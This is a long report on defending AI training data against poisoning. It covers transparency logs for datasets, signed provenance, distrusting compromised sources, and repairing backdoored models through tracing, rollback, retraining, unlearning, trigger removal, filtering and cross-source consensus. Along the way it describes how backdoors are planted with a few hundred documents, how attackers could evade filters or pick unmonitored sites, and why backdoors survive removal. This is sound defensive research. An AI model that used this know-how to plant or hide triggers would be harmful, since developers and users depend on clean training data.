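Carlini and colleagues proposed something like Certificate Transparency (CT) for training data in 2023. Their other defences, such as checking hashes, depend on a dataset's maintainer being honest and sending everyone the same list. An intruder who broke into the maintainer's systems might send most customers a clean dataset and one AI company a poisoned one, with the hashes changed to match.

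Carlini and colleagues suggest that maintainers publish all the records they distribute. For an image dataset, each record would hold the image's web address, label or caption, and hash. Every customer could then check that its copy matched everyone else's, and outsiders could report wrong labels and expired addresses over time. People who compile complete text collections could do the same for the whole corpus. Carlini and colleagues would also like public records of each version of the downloading software, so that nobody could secretly give selected users a malicious version.

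They sketched this idea in a few sentences and didn't build or test it. It would work well against a dishonest maintainer, since comparing two hashes is quick and the result is indisputable. It would protect less against dishonest websites, because if an attacker poisoned a page before the maintainer first collected it, every customer would receive the same poisoned page with the same correct hash.

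### A log for training data

Laurie and colleagues describe CT as a general way to log any data, not just certificates, as long as there is a rule for what the log accepts. For training data, the rule could require a signature from the developer or an approved source on every entry. Without such a rule, anyone could flood the log with junk.

The table gives one possible design.

| | Web pages | Purchased and post-training data |
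|---|---|---|
| What an entry holds | Source, page address, time of collection, hash of the original page, hash of the extracted text | Supplier, delivery date, hash of each file, coded reference to each worker |
| Who signs | The developer, and the publisher if it takes part | The supplier and the developer |
| Who monitors | Publishers, researchers, paid monitoring services | The supplier, an independent auditor |
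| What stays confidential | The text, filter settings, the weight given to each source | The examples, workers' names, prices, users' conversations |

Logging every page separately would be possible but clumsy. At 1,000 tokens a page, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has 15 billion pages, and their hashes alone would take up 480 gigabytes:

15 billion × 32 bytes = 480 billion bytes

A developer could instead build a separate tree for each source every time it crawled, and log only the top hash. A list of 1,000 sources crawled monthly would produce just 12,000 public entries a year. A newspaper with a million pages could ask for proof that a particular page was in its tree, and the proof would need only 20 hashes. The newspaper would also need the list of addresses collected from its site, which the developer could supply privately.

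A plain hash can reveal which pages a developer used, because anyone who suspected a certain page could hash it and look for a match. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe a safer option called a cryptographic commitment. The developer publishes the commitment, which reveals nothing about the data. The developer can later show the data to a regulator, but can't swap it for different data in the meantime. One simple way to make a commitment is to hash the data together with a long random number and keep the number secret.

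The NSA and its partner agencies recommend that developers keep a similar internal record, a signed ledger that staff can add to but not edit. Anyone who permanently changes a piece of data saves the new version as a new entry and describes the change. The agencies accept that developers may need to delete old data. If the ledger contains only hashes, the developer can delete the text and still keep the record, but nobody could then check the deleted text for poison.

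A data log would need to last longer than a certificate log. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older type of log at the end of February 2026. Closing a certificate log does little harm when certificates expire within about a year. But developers may reuse a web page for a decade, so several organisations should keep full copies of a data log.

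Enforcement is the hardest part to copy. A browser can reject a certificate that isn't in a log, and the company that makes the browser usually didn't issue the certificate. An AI developer, however, would both log the training data and train the model. Its software could refuse unlogged files, but outsiders couldn't confirm that it did. Balan and colleagues know of no system that can prove every step from raw data to a model's answer.

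*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that proves a model was fine-tuned on data the developer had committed to, without revealing which examples it used at each step. Each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, even though this kind of fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The method is nowhere near practical for pretraining a frontier model, which adjusts all of the model's parameters and uses vastly more data.

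This matters a great deal if the public wants to use the log to check on the developer. It matters less if the log's purpose is to catch poison, because a developer that wants help finding bad pages has no reason to hide them from people who might spot them.

### What a publisher could recognise

Certificate Transparency works because a domain's owner knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognize any it didn't request. A publisher can similarly recognize a page it never wrote, but many attacks don't produce such a page.

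| Attack | Who could notice | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder publishes a new article | The publisher | An address its editors never approved |
| Intruder alters an old article | The publisher | A new hash for an article nobody had edited |
| Attacker buys an expired domain | Anyone with registration records | Pages collected after the change of owner |
| Bad edit gets into a Wikipedia snapshot | Wikipedia's editors | A version they had already undone |
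| Stranger posts a comment | The publisher, with difficulty | A new hash, as with any new comment |
| Maintainer sends one customer a different dataset | The customer | A hash that doesn't match its copy |
| Dishonest editor or propaganda outlet publishes a harmful page | Nobody, from its origin alone | An ordinary entry |

An attacker who has recruited an editor leaves a log entry that looks normal, because the publisher approved the page, its signature is valid and the hash matches. The same is true of every article on a Pravda site. In either case, someone would have to read the page to suspect anything.

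Altered articles are also harder to recognise than they appear in the table, because harmless changes produce new hashes too. A publisher would need to run the developer's extraction software on its own copy of each page and compare the results. Few publishers would do this by hand, so developers would have to provide a free tool to automate it.

Publishers have less reason than domain owners to check a log for attacks, because a fraudulent certificate for a bank puts the bank's own customers at risk, while a poisoned newspaper article mainly harms the AI company and its users. Many publishers would still read the log to find out whether a developer had used their work without paying. This would help security because publishers searching for their own articles might also find one they never published. But the risk that publishers will find unpaid use gives developers a strong motive not to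 publish a log at all.

A log could still be useful if only some publishers checked it. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of noticing strange pages under its name. An attacker who needs only one site has an 80% chance of escaping notice. If a cap on new pages forces the attacker to use ten sites, the chance that at least one publisher notices is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%

The 20% is invented, and a careful attacker would choose sites whose owners never check. Still, the example shows that a log and a cap work better together than either alone, because one report would be enough to make the developer examine other recent additions.

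### Should the list of sources be public?

Attackers can use a public list to choose their targets. Carlini and colleagues' attack on expired domains depended on the datasets' published lists of addresses. Without them, an attacker would have had to guess which of the millions of expired domains were worth buying.

Keeping the largest sources secret gives little protection, because any attacker would guess that developers train on Wikipedia and GitHub. An attacker who runs a website can also often tell from its visitor records whether a developer's crawler is collecting from it. Root stores are public too, and nobody seriously proposes hiding the names of CAs.

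The same dispute arose over CT. According to DigiCert, some customers used to ask the company to keep certificates out of the logs because the domain names revealed private plans or details of their networks. Google ended this by requiring CAs to log all public website certificates by 15 June 2026. Browser makers could insist on logging because customers who want secrecy can use private certificates instead, though browsers don't trust these by default.

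An AI developer could publish the names of its large training data sources, which many people can check for problems, and let the owner of each smaller site see only that site's entries. Few people watch a retired mechanic's blog, so naming it would help attackers more than defenders. An independent auditor could see the whole list. Hicks describes this general approach, in which an operator removes or hides sensitive details before releasing a log and gives different groups different levels of access.

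A developer can announce what it has already collected without saying when it will crawl next. Attackers can't change the stored copies, though they could reasonably expect the developer to return to the same sites. Publishers would need time to object before training began. If the developer waited a month, it would train without the newest data, but that seems a small loss for most web text.

### What the European Union requires

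The European Union's summary of training content is the closest thing in law to a public source list. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires each provider to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission encourages but does not require providers to answer rights holders who ask about unlisted domains.

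Even a perfect list of this kind would be of limited use against poisoning. It leaves out nine-tenths of the domains, which are the smaller sites that fewer people watch, and gives no page addresses or hashes. Providers don't have to publish it until the model goes on sale, after training is over. The rule also covers only pages that a company crawled itself or had crawled for it. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would name that dataset and wouldn't have to list any websites.

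In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four published summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and a similar document from Microsoft. By December, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic for Claude Opus 5 and Google for the Gemini 3 Pro family. These summaries describe the crawled sites only by type, so a newspaper can't tell whether it was included. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and could use that power to make providers name the sites.

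The format is another obstacle. Blankvoort and colleagues found that providers filled in the same template very differently, because much of it asks for free text. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A person can see that this doesn't answer the question, but software can't easily compare hundreds of such documents. The Commission could require the domain list as a file in a fixed format, updated whenever the summary is. Providers that keep training a model already have to update its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

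### Signed records of where data came from

A log can show what a developer collected and when, and a digital signature can show who vouched for it. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original version of every dataset and having whoever changes it later sign the new version. The developer could then trace any poison it found to the person or company that introduced it.

The best-known system for signing individual files is C2PA, which Balan and colleagues describe. Some cameras and image generators already use it to attach a signed record of who made a file, when and with what tools, along with a hash that ties the record to that file. If someone combines several files, the new record can point to the records of the originals. A record can also state whether the creator allows AI training.

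Editing breaks the link, because it changes the file's hash. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust that software, and an attacker who took control of it could sign anything. A publisher's signature on a web article likewise stops matching when a developer strips out the menus and advertisements. The developer would have to check the signature first, then sign the shortened text and keep a link to the original.

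A valid signature also doesn't make a page true or safe. The agencies quote a warning that provenance records can't by themselves show whether content is true. RT could sign all its articles, and an intruder with a newspaper's signing key could sign forgeries in its name. A log would help with the stolen key, because the newspaper could look there for signatures it hadn't made.

These safeguards depend on signatures that nobody can forge. In December 2026 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithms and described the newer US post-quantum standards as unaffected. The NSA and its partners had already advised developers in 2025 to sign training data with quantum-resistant methods, which now looks like the minimum for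 any new system.

A log can keep old signatures trustworthy even after attackers learn to forge new ones. Suppose a publisher signed and logged an article in 2026, and an attacker learned to forge such signatures in 2028. If several organisations had saved the log's top hash in 2027, the publisher could still prove that its signature was older than the attack. This works only if the hash function remains sound, so a training-data log should record hashes from two different functions. An attacker would then have to break both to rewrite an old entry.

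## Withdrawing trust from a source

An AI developer that drops a source makes only its future models safer. A model already trained on the source keeps whatever it learned, and nobody has yet shown a way to remove it reliably without a lot of compute. By contrast, when a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority (CA), users are safer from their next connection onwards.

### Three ways to withdraw trust on the web

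Browser makers and CAs have three main options:

- **Revocation** cancels one certificate, for instance because someone has stolen its key.
- **Removing a root** makes browsers reject every certificate that depends on it. It was the safe response to the DigiNotar break-in, but it also breaks the websites of innocent customers.
- **Dated distrust** rejects only certificates issued after a certain day, which gives existing customers time to move.

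Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) shows how dated distrust works. Chrome rejects certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock if their earliest public-log timestamp is later than 31 July 2025. It relies on the logs' timestamps because a certificate authority can write a false date on its own certificate, as WoSign did. Older certificates kept working until they expired. Certificates could last at most 398 days at the time, so the last of these should have expired by early September 2026.

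Dated distrust works only in software that can apply the cut-off date. SSLMate's *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (2024) surveyed prominent non-browser programs that use Mozilla's root list and predicted that most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates after Firefox began rejecting them.

### Why revocation worked badly

A browser can check whether a certificate has been revoked by downloading the CA's list of revoked certificates or by asking the CA's server about that certificate. Both methods have long been unreliable. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that a page may load content from many domains, each with its own certificate, so a browser may have to wait for dozens of answers. Asking the CA also reveals which site the user is visiting.

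If no answer came, browsers usually connected anyway, because otherwise one broken server at a CA would have made all its customers' websites unreachable. The check therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could intercept a connection, since that attacker could usually block the query too.

CAs also revoke certificates late. The essay *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* describes rules that give them 24 hours for serious problems and five days for others. It lists recent cases in which Entrust, VikingCloud and Telekom Security missed these deadlines. In most such cases, according to the essay, the CA only had to file another incident report.

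Expiry is much more dependable, because the browser only has to compare the certificate's end date with the clock. The first version of the industry's common rules let certificates last 60 months. The 2025 ballot set the latest series of cuts, and Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* gives the dates. The last column below assumes that someone steals a certificate's key at a random moment in the certificate's life.

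| Issued on or after | Longest lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

Nobody voted against the ballot, though five CAs abstained. It also cuts how long a CA can rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. The limit is now 200 days, as the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July.

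Even 47 days is long enough for a serious attack. DigiNotar's fraudulent Google certificate dated from 10 July 2011. Under a 47-day limit it would have expired on about 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it and more than three weeks after the large-scale interception in Iran began. Let's Encrypt has planned certificates that last six days. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (2025) reports that the programs Certbot and Caddy had already added support for them.

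A developer can borrow the idea by letting every approval expire unless someone renews it. If the reviewers are too busy to review a forum again, the crawler stops collecting from it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the expiry doesn't remove pages the crawler has already collected, or anything a model has learned from them.

### Authorities too big to remove

*Beyond Distrust* criticizes browser makers for trusting a certificate authority (CA) either completely or not at all. Removing a CA does so much damage that no one considers it until the CA has behaved very badly, and the essay suggests that the largest CAs may be "too big to fail".

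That is slightly overstated. Browser makers removed Symantec despite its size, and they later stopped trusting Entrust, one of the essay's examples. Let's Encrypt would be much harder to remove, because doing so suddenly would make a large part of the web unreachable.

The essay proposes three sanctions short of removal, each of which a CA could have lifted by improving:

- **Shorter lifetimes.** A CA that revokes certificates late would have to issue shorter ones, falling in steps from 180 days to 90, 30 and finally 10.
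- **No extended validation.** The CA would lose the right to issue certificates that also confirm a website owner's legal identity.
- **Fewer domains.** The CA could no longer issue certificates for important endings such as .com. A new CA might start with about 100 little-used endings and earn the rest.

Shorter certificate lifetimes are the best of the three sanctions because a bad certificate then expires quickly even if the certificate authority (CA) fails to revoke it. Losing extended validation would do little for security, since an attacker needs only a basic certificate to impersonate a site. All three sanctions work only if browser makers are willing to use them against a CA that most of the web needs.

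### Wikipedia and GitHub

Some data sources are also hard to give up. Almost any allowlist would include Wikipedia, and a coding model trained without GitHub would lose much of the world's public code. If a developer learned that someone had taken over several Wikipedia administrators' accounts, it would probably want a milder response than banning Wikipedia.

| Sanction for a CA | Equivalent for a data source | Example |
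|---|---|---|
| Shorter certificate lifetimes | Approval lapses sooner | Review a code host's defences before every crawl |
| No extended validation | No place in the final training stage, and no repetition | Use Wikipedia once, early in training |
| Fewer domains | Only named parts of the source | Accept 5,000 reviewed repositories and no others |
| Dated distrust | Only copies made before a certain day | Use last December's Wikipedia |

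These sanctions would protect the developer but do little to reform Wikipedia, whose volunteers have no reason to care whether an AI company uses this month's edition. A data vendor would care, so a developer could reasonably tell a vendor what it must fix to regain full approval.

Distrusting a source only from a cut-off date onward works better for data than for certificates. A certificate issued before the cut-off soon expires, but an article saved and hashed before a break-in stays useful for years. A developer who stopped trusting Wikipedia today could keep training on last year's copy and lose only recent events and corrections. A source such as Wikipedia is therefore much easier to suspend than a certificate authority such as Let's Encrypt.

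Freezing a code host has a bigger downside, because programmers keep changing the software that a coding model has to use. A model trained only on old repositories would recommend functions that no longer exist. The developer could keep the frozen copy for general use and add new versions of the most important projects after reviewing each one.

The developer also has to choose a snapshot from the right date. Intruders are often inside a system for weeks before anyone notices, and the first known bad edit may not be the first one. If the earliest known bad edit dates from March, a snapshot from the previous autumn is safer than one from February.

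### A model can't check its sources again

A browser checks its root store every time it connects, so Chrome could quickly protect users from eMudhra's weak certificates. A language model's sources are not checked again after training, and their influence is spread across billions of parameters, mixed with that of the rest of the training data.

Dropping a poisoned source protects future models, provided that no copies of the poisoned data remain in other datasets, but it does not fix models already trained on that data. A developer who discovers poison in a finished model can try to find the poisoned data, go back to an earlier version, retrain, remove the behaviour the poison caused or limit how people use the model.

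### Finding the poisoned data

A developer with good provenance records could look up which documents came from the source and when the model trained on them. Otherwise, the developer has to infer this from the model's behaviour.

Researchers have had some success tracing bad behaviour back to poisoned examples in small datasets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted a backdoor in about 250 (5%) of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Starting from a prompt that triggered the backdoor, its method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a similar tool for coding models. The tool summarises the unsafe behaviour as a "fingerprint", then has a language model judge which training examples implement the same behaviour.

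Both methods begin with an example of the model misbehaving, so they can't help a developer who knows only that a website was hacked. They also search fine-tuning data. A pretraining corpus can have billions of documents, so the developer would first need to narrow the search using little compute.

Removing most of the poisoned data may not be enough. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found in experiments that even retraining could fail when the researchers removed only 80% of the manipulated examples, which had made up just 1% of the training data. The fixed-count results for simple backdoors suggest why. If an attacker plants 2,000 documents and the developer finds and removes 80% of them, the remaining 400 could still be enough to implant the backdoor.

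With provenance records, the developer can discard everything collected from the source since the break-in, without having to recognise which pages are poisoned. Removing every poisoned page is well worth losing some harmless ones.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints during training in case something goes wrong. If one was saved before the model trained on any poisoned documents, the developer can restart from it without the poisoned data.

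Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that exactly removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. During training, it records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the other settings. To delete some examples, it loads the last checkpoint from before they were used and repeats the rest of the run with blanks in place of those examples. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the repaired version matched a separately run reference version bit for bit.

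For that model, the records took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint. But the system has to be running from the start, and Abdullah X tested it only on single processors, while frontier training uses many thousands. An exact match is useful for an auditor who wants to verify the deletion, but a developer who only wants to get rid of the poison could restart from the clean checkpoint without matching the original run so closely.

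The larger problem is that developers shuffle their data, so the first poisoned document usually turns up early. Suppose *m* poisoned documents sit at random places in a run. They divide it into *m* + 1 stretches of equal average length, and only the first stretch is clean. The share of training the developer must repeat is therefore, on average, about

*m* ÷ (*m* + 1)

| Poisoned documents, scattered at random | Share of training to repeat |
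|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 250 | 99.6% |

Going back to a checkpoint therefore avoids almost no retraining against a typical backdoor. It works much better when the bad data is all in one late batch. In one of Abdullah X's tests, 203 bad examples near the end of a run required repeating 41% of the run, and more frequent checkpoints would have reduced that further.

A developer could plan for this by saving newly collected text for the end of training. Removing that text would then take little retraining, but any poison in it might have more effect, because models remember late data better. For most sources, it seems wiser to hold very recent pages for the next run.

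### Retraining

Retraining from scratch without the bad data is the most reliable remedy, if the developer has identified all of it. It is also the most expensive. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call it computationally prohibitive for large models. The developer must also repeat post-training, because the earlier post-training adjusted only the old model.

The extra cost may be much smaller for a company that is about to train a new model anyway. It can withdraw the poisoned model early and make sure its replacement is clean. This works only if the replacement is trained from scratch, because a new version built on the same pretrained model would inherit the backdoor.

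### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. If they worked, they would be ideal for undoing the effects of poisoning, because they would give the same result as retraining with a fraction of the compute.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods. They poisoned 1.5% or more of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. They gave the methods generous conditions, with every poisoned example identified and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. No method matched retraining across the attacks, and one cut a language model's accuracy by about 10%.

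Standard tests would have missed much of this failure. Researchers often judge unlearning by whether an outsider can still tell that a document was in the training data. Most of the methods looked successful on that test even though the poison still affected the model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for an explanation in simpler models and found that poisoned examples shifted a model further than ordinary ones did, and in directions that training on clean data barely affected. This may partly explain why further clean training is a weak remedy for backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their poisoned Pythia model on clean data, the backdoor weakened slowly but didn't disappear.

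One common method, gradient ascent, can also leave a trigger working with a different effect. It trains the model to make the attacker's chosen answer less likely. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show why this can go wrong. A classifier gives each possible answer a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities *p*. If *L* is the model's error on the attacker's answer, then

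∂*L*/∂*z* = *p* − 1 for the attacker's answer, and ∂*L*/∂*z* = *p* for every other answer

Gradient ascent moves each score in the direction that increases *L*. The score for the attacker's answer falls and the others rise, with the most likely of the others rising most. Suppose a backdoor makes a news classifier label any article containing the trigger as sport. After gradient ascent, the trigger might make the classifier label all those articles as business instead, and the backdoor would seem completely removed in a test that counted only "sport" labels.

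Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. That is a better goal, but the developer has to know or reconstruct the trigger, and the researchers tested the method only on classifiers.

The most encouraging results come from a method that uses old checkpoints. Rezaei and colleagues take a checkpoint from before the model saw the bad data and fine-tune it on that data alone. The resulting change in its parameters is an estimate of what the bad data does to a model. They then subtract that change from the finished model:

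θ<sub>repaired</sub> = θ<sub>final</sub> − α(θ<sub>bad</sub> − θ<sub>early</sub>)

Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and α sets how much to subtract. In one test, the researchers trained models on false information about well-known people and things, then asked the models 1,051 questions about those people and things. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
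|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the false information | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| Trained on it | 44.3 | 37.6 |
| After the best of five other methods | 49.2 | 40.3 |
| After subtraction, using the latest clean checkpoint | 64.0 | 47.8 |

For OLMo, using a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier still restored the score to 45.7. A developer therefore wouldn't need a checkpoint from just before the poison, which makes the method far more practical than repeating the training run. But the developer must still know which documents to subtract. Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on facts and books, and a backdoor may be harder to remove than a false belief.

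### Removing a trigger nobody has found

A developer may know that a source was compromised but not what the attacker planted. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), Forethought asked whether a developer could plant triggers of its own and then train them out, in the hope of also removing the attacker's unknown trigger.

Five months later, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) gave a partial yes. The researchers studied models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each with eight backdoors. Each backdoor had a trigger that made the model switch to French or German, describe something good or bad, write in capitals or lower case, or print one of two fixed sentences. The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked what happened to the other seven.

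Removing one backdoor often disabled several of the others too. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no such effect, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The method also worked on the language-switching backdoors that the makers of the Gaperon models had planted during the original pretraining.

The fixed sentences were the main exception, surviving almost every attempt to remove them indirectly. An attacker's malicious command might well behave the same way. All eight triggers were also three rare words in a row, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. A developer who tried this on a real attack could not tell whether it had worked, because testing a backdoor requires knowing its trigger.

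Removal is still worth trying, since it took only about 84 million tokens of training and didn't noticeably harm the models' general abilities. But on this evidence, a developer shouldn't declare a model safe afterwards.

### Restricting the model

The fastest remedy is to stop using the model for anything dangerous. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch customers to an older model the same day. It can also remove the model's ability to run commands, or have another system check its output. If the trigger is known, a filter can block requests that contain it. None of this works for a model whose parameters the developer has published, because people will keep using their own copies.

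Restrictions don't undo what the model has already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model whose developer discovers nine months after release that it was poisoned. By then the model has written nearly all the new code at many companies and government agencies, and nobody can tell which parts are safe. A developer that kept records of which model version wrote which code could at least tell customers which code to check.

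### Compromised in March, discovered in September

An invented example shows how much records help. In March, an intruder plants 300 poisoned pages on a technical website with a million pages. A developer that has approved the site crawls it in April and trains a model on it in June. In September, the site's owner discovers the break-in and announces it.

| Month | Developer with records | Developer without records |
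|---|---|---|
| Before March | Saves and hashes a copy of the site in February | Keeps no separate copy |
| April | Logs the address and hash of every page it collects | Mixes the pages into its corpus without noting their source |
| June | Records the order of the data and keeps its checkpoints | Keeps only the finished model |
| September | Identifies every suspect page and every affected model | Can't tell whether the model trained on the poison |

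The first developer compares April's pages with February's. Suppose 40,000 are new or changed. The 300 poisoned pages must be among them, unless the break-in began earlier than anyone thinks. The developer discards all 40,000 and uses February's copy of the site in future, so it loses almost nothing.

It can also check what happened to those 40,000 pages before June. If its filters had already removed nearly all of them, the danger may be small. If not, it can move customers to an older model that its records show finished training before April, then try the cheaper repairs while it decides whether to retrain.

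Even with records, the developer would have to repeat almost all of the run if 40,000 suspect pages were scattered through it, because the first probably appeared within moments of the start. If the developer had instead held April's new pages back until the last fifth of training, it could return to a checkpoint from before that point and repeat only the last fifth and post-training.

The second developer has much worse choices. It can drop the site from future training, but it has no clean copy to use instead and may miss duplicates of the poisoned pages in other datasets. It doesn't know which of its models are affected, so it can't choose a safe one to switch to. It has no list of documents to subtract, and it can't test for a trigger unless the site's owner can supply the poisoned pages. It must either retrain without anything that might have come from the site or keep running a model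 that may be poisoned.

Neither developer would have caught the attack by waiting a week or a month before using new pages, because the poison went unnoticed for six months. A six-month wait would probably have worked, and it would do little harm for a site full of old technical manuals. For news or fast-changing software, the developer would do better to have someone review the changed pages before June.

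The model may also have written training data for its successor between June and September. The first developer can find those documents if it recorded which model wrote them. The second developer may train its next model on them months after dropping the website.

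## Checking the content that trusted sources supply

A developer that vets its sources carefully will still sometimes train on poisoned text from one of them. Hashes, snapshot delays and provenance logs can show that a page changed and who supplied it, but not whether the text would harm a model. To find that out, the developer has to check the text itself, and then the model trained on it.

### What a very good filter lets through

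The obvious check is a filter that scores each document and discards the suspicious ones. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good it would have to be. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and an attacker who needs 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, to plant a backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, one document in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to submit a thousand times as many:

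250 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 250,000

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents to submit for 250 to get through |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

The 250,000 documents hold about 287 million tokens, or only 0.00029% of the imagined corpus. On the open web, someone with text-generating software could publish that many pages fairly cheaply, and the Pravda network has already published far more. An allowlist makes the same filter much more useful. If the developer accepts at most 25 new pages from any one account between reviews, the attacker needs 10,000 accounts on approved sites to place them all.

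The calculation assumes that the filter never discards a clean document, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean pages in a corpus of 15 billion, it would flag 150 million of them along with the attacker's 250,000. Only about one flagged page in 600 would be poisoned, and no company could have people read every flagged page.

The developer could discard everything the filter flags, but the filter would probably make its mistakes on unusual text, such as dialect, old manuals and odd code, which a model can't easily learn from anything else. Losing that text would matter more than losing a random 1% of the corpus, which would have little effect.

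The thousandfold figure also assumes that the filter has the same, independent chance of catching each poisoned document. Real filters tend to miss whole types of attack. If a filter catches 999 of 1,000 types completely and misses the last one entirely, its average catch rate is 99.9%, but only against attackers who choose a type at random. A serious attacker would look for the type the filter misses and, after finding it, would need only 250 documents.

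For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret and dividing the work between teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. They admit that this slows the work and may produce worse filters.

A weak filter can still be useful as an alarm. If it has an independent 1% chance of catching each poisoned document, the chance that it catches at least one of 250 is

1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup> ≈ 92%

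A developer who knows where a flagged document came from can examine everything else from the same account. This works only if there are few enough false alarms to investigate. Investigating them all is impractical for 15 billion pages but manageable for the new pages on an approved site. If a site adds 1,000 pages a month and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to read about ten false alarms a month.

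### Filters in tests

Crude poison can be easy to filter. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted poison that taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt, using less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that a company had trained on their data. An off-the-shelf quality classifier from NVIDIA labelled every poisoned document as low quality.

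The researchers also suggest filtering by perplexity. The poisoned text averaged 8.6, but they give no figure for clean text, so it is unclear how much good writing a cut-off that catches the poison would remove. They had also made no attempt to disguise the poison. Their result shows that developers should still run simple filters, because some attackers will be careless.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed the filter in *TraceGuard* to catch poisoned examples that look normal. They reasoned that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples all push it in the same direction, so the examples should have something in common. For instance, the same phrase might keep appearing beside unrelated pictures in a collection of captioned images. The filter ranks examples by several such signs and removes those that rank highly on more than one.

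In tests on 19 attacks against models that learn from images and text, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter by this measure removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. Against models trained on the data that the first filter kept, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

Those are impressive results, but the failures matter more for a frontier corpus:

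- **Leftover poison.** The filter removed 91% of the poison in one attack, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison cut it to 1.6%.
- **Small doses.** With another attack, the filter missed the poison at all four of the rates tested below 5% of the data. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted needed far less than that.
- **Attackers who know the filter.** When the attacker adapted to the filter, its catch rate fell to 13% in one test and 1% in another. In the second case, the changes also ruined most of the attack.
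- **Clean data.** The filter removed between 5% and 10% of poison-free data from a single source, and 20% when the researchers mixed several sources.

The last result suggests running this kind of filter on each source separately, which is easy for a developer with an allowlist. The filter would then be less likely to flag ordinary differences between a law library and a cookery site as suspicious.

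The most worrying result comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in which none of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped the paper's poisoning attack. However, the experiments covered only fine-tuning, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of poison. The attack's success also depended on the poison's share of the data, whereas a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough for the simple backdoors. Mixing data from several vendors and capping each one's share should therefore help against this attack.

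Filters are worth running, but these results don't show that a dataset can be trusted once it passes one. Who supplied the examples may be better evidence of whether they are poisoned than their content, especially for post-training data.

### Agreement between sources

A developer could also accept a claim only if several independent sources make it. This works well for widely reported facts. If one compromised news site gives the wrong winner of an election, hundreds of others will contradict it. If each of three sources has an independent 1% chance of carrying a planted claim, the chance that all three carry it is one in a million.

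In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) built something similar for fine-tuning. They trained a separate copy of a model on each source's data. The copies together wrote new training answers, one token at a time, and the researchers trained a fresh model on those answers. In the strictest version, the researchers gave each possible token the lowest probability any copy assigned it, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one.

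Suppose three copies assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.04 to a token. The average is 0.23, so averaging would let one source have a large effect. Taking the minimum, 0.04, would remove nearly all of that source's influence.

In one test, two sources both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught it a different unwanted opening word. The final model ended 94% of its answers with a joke and never used either opening word.

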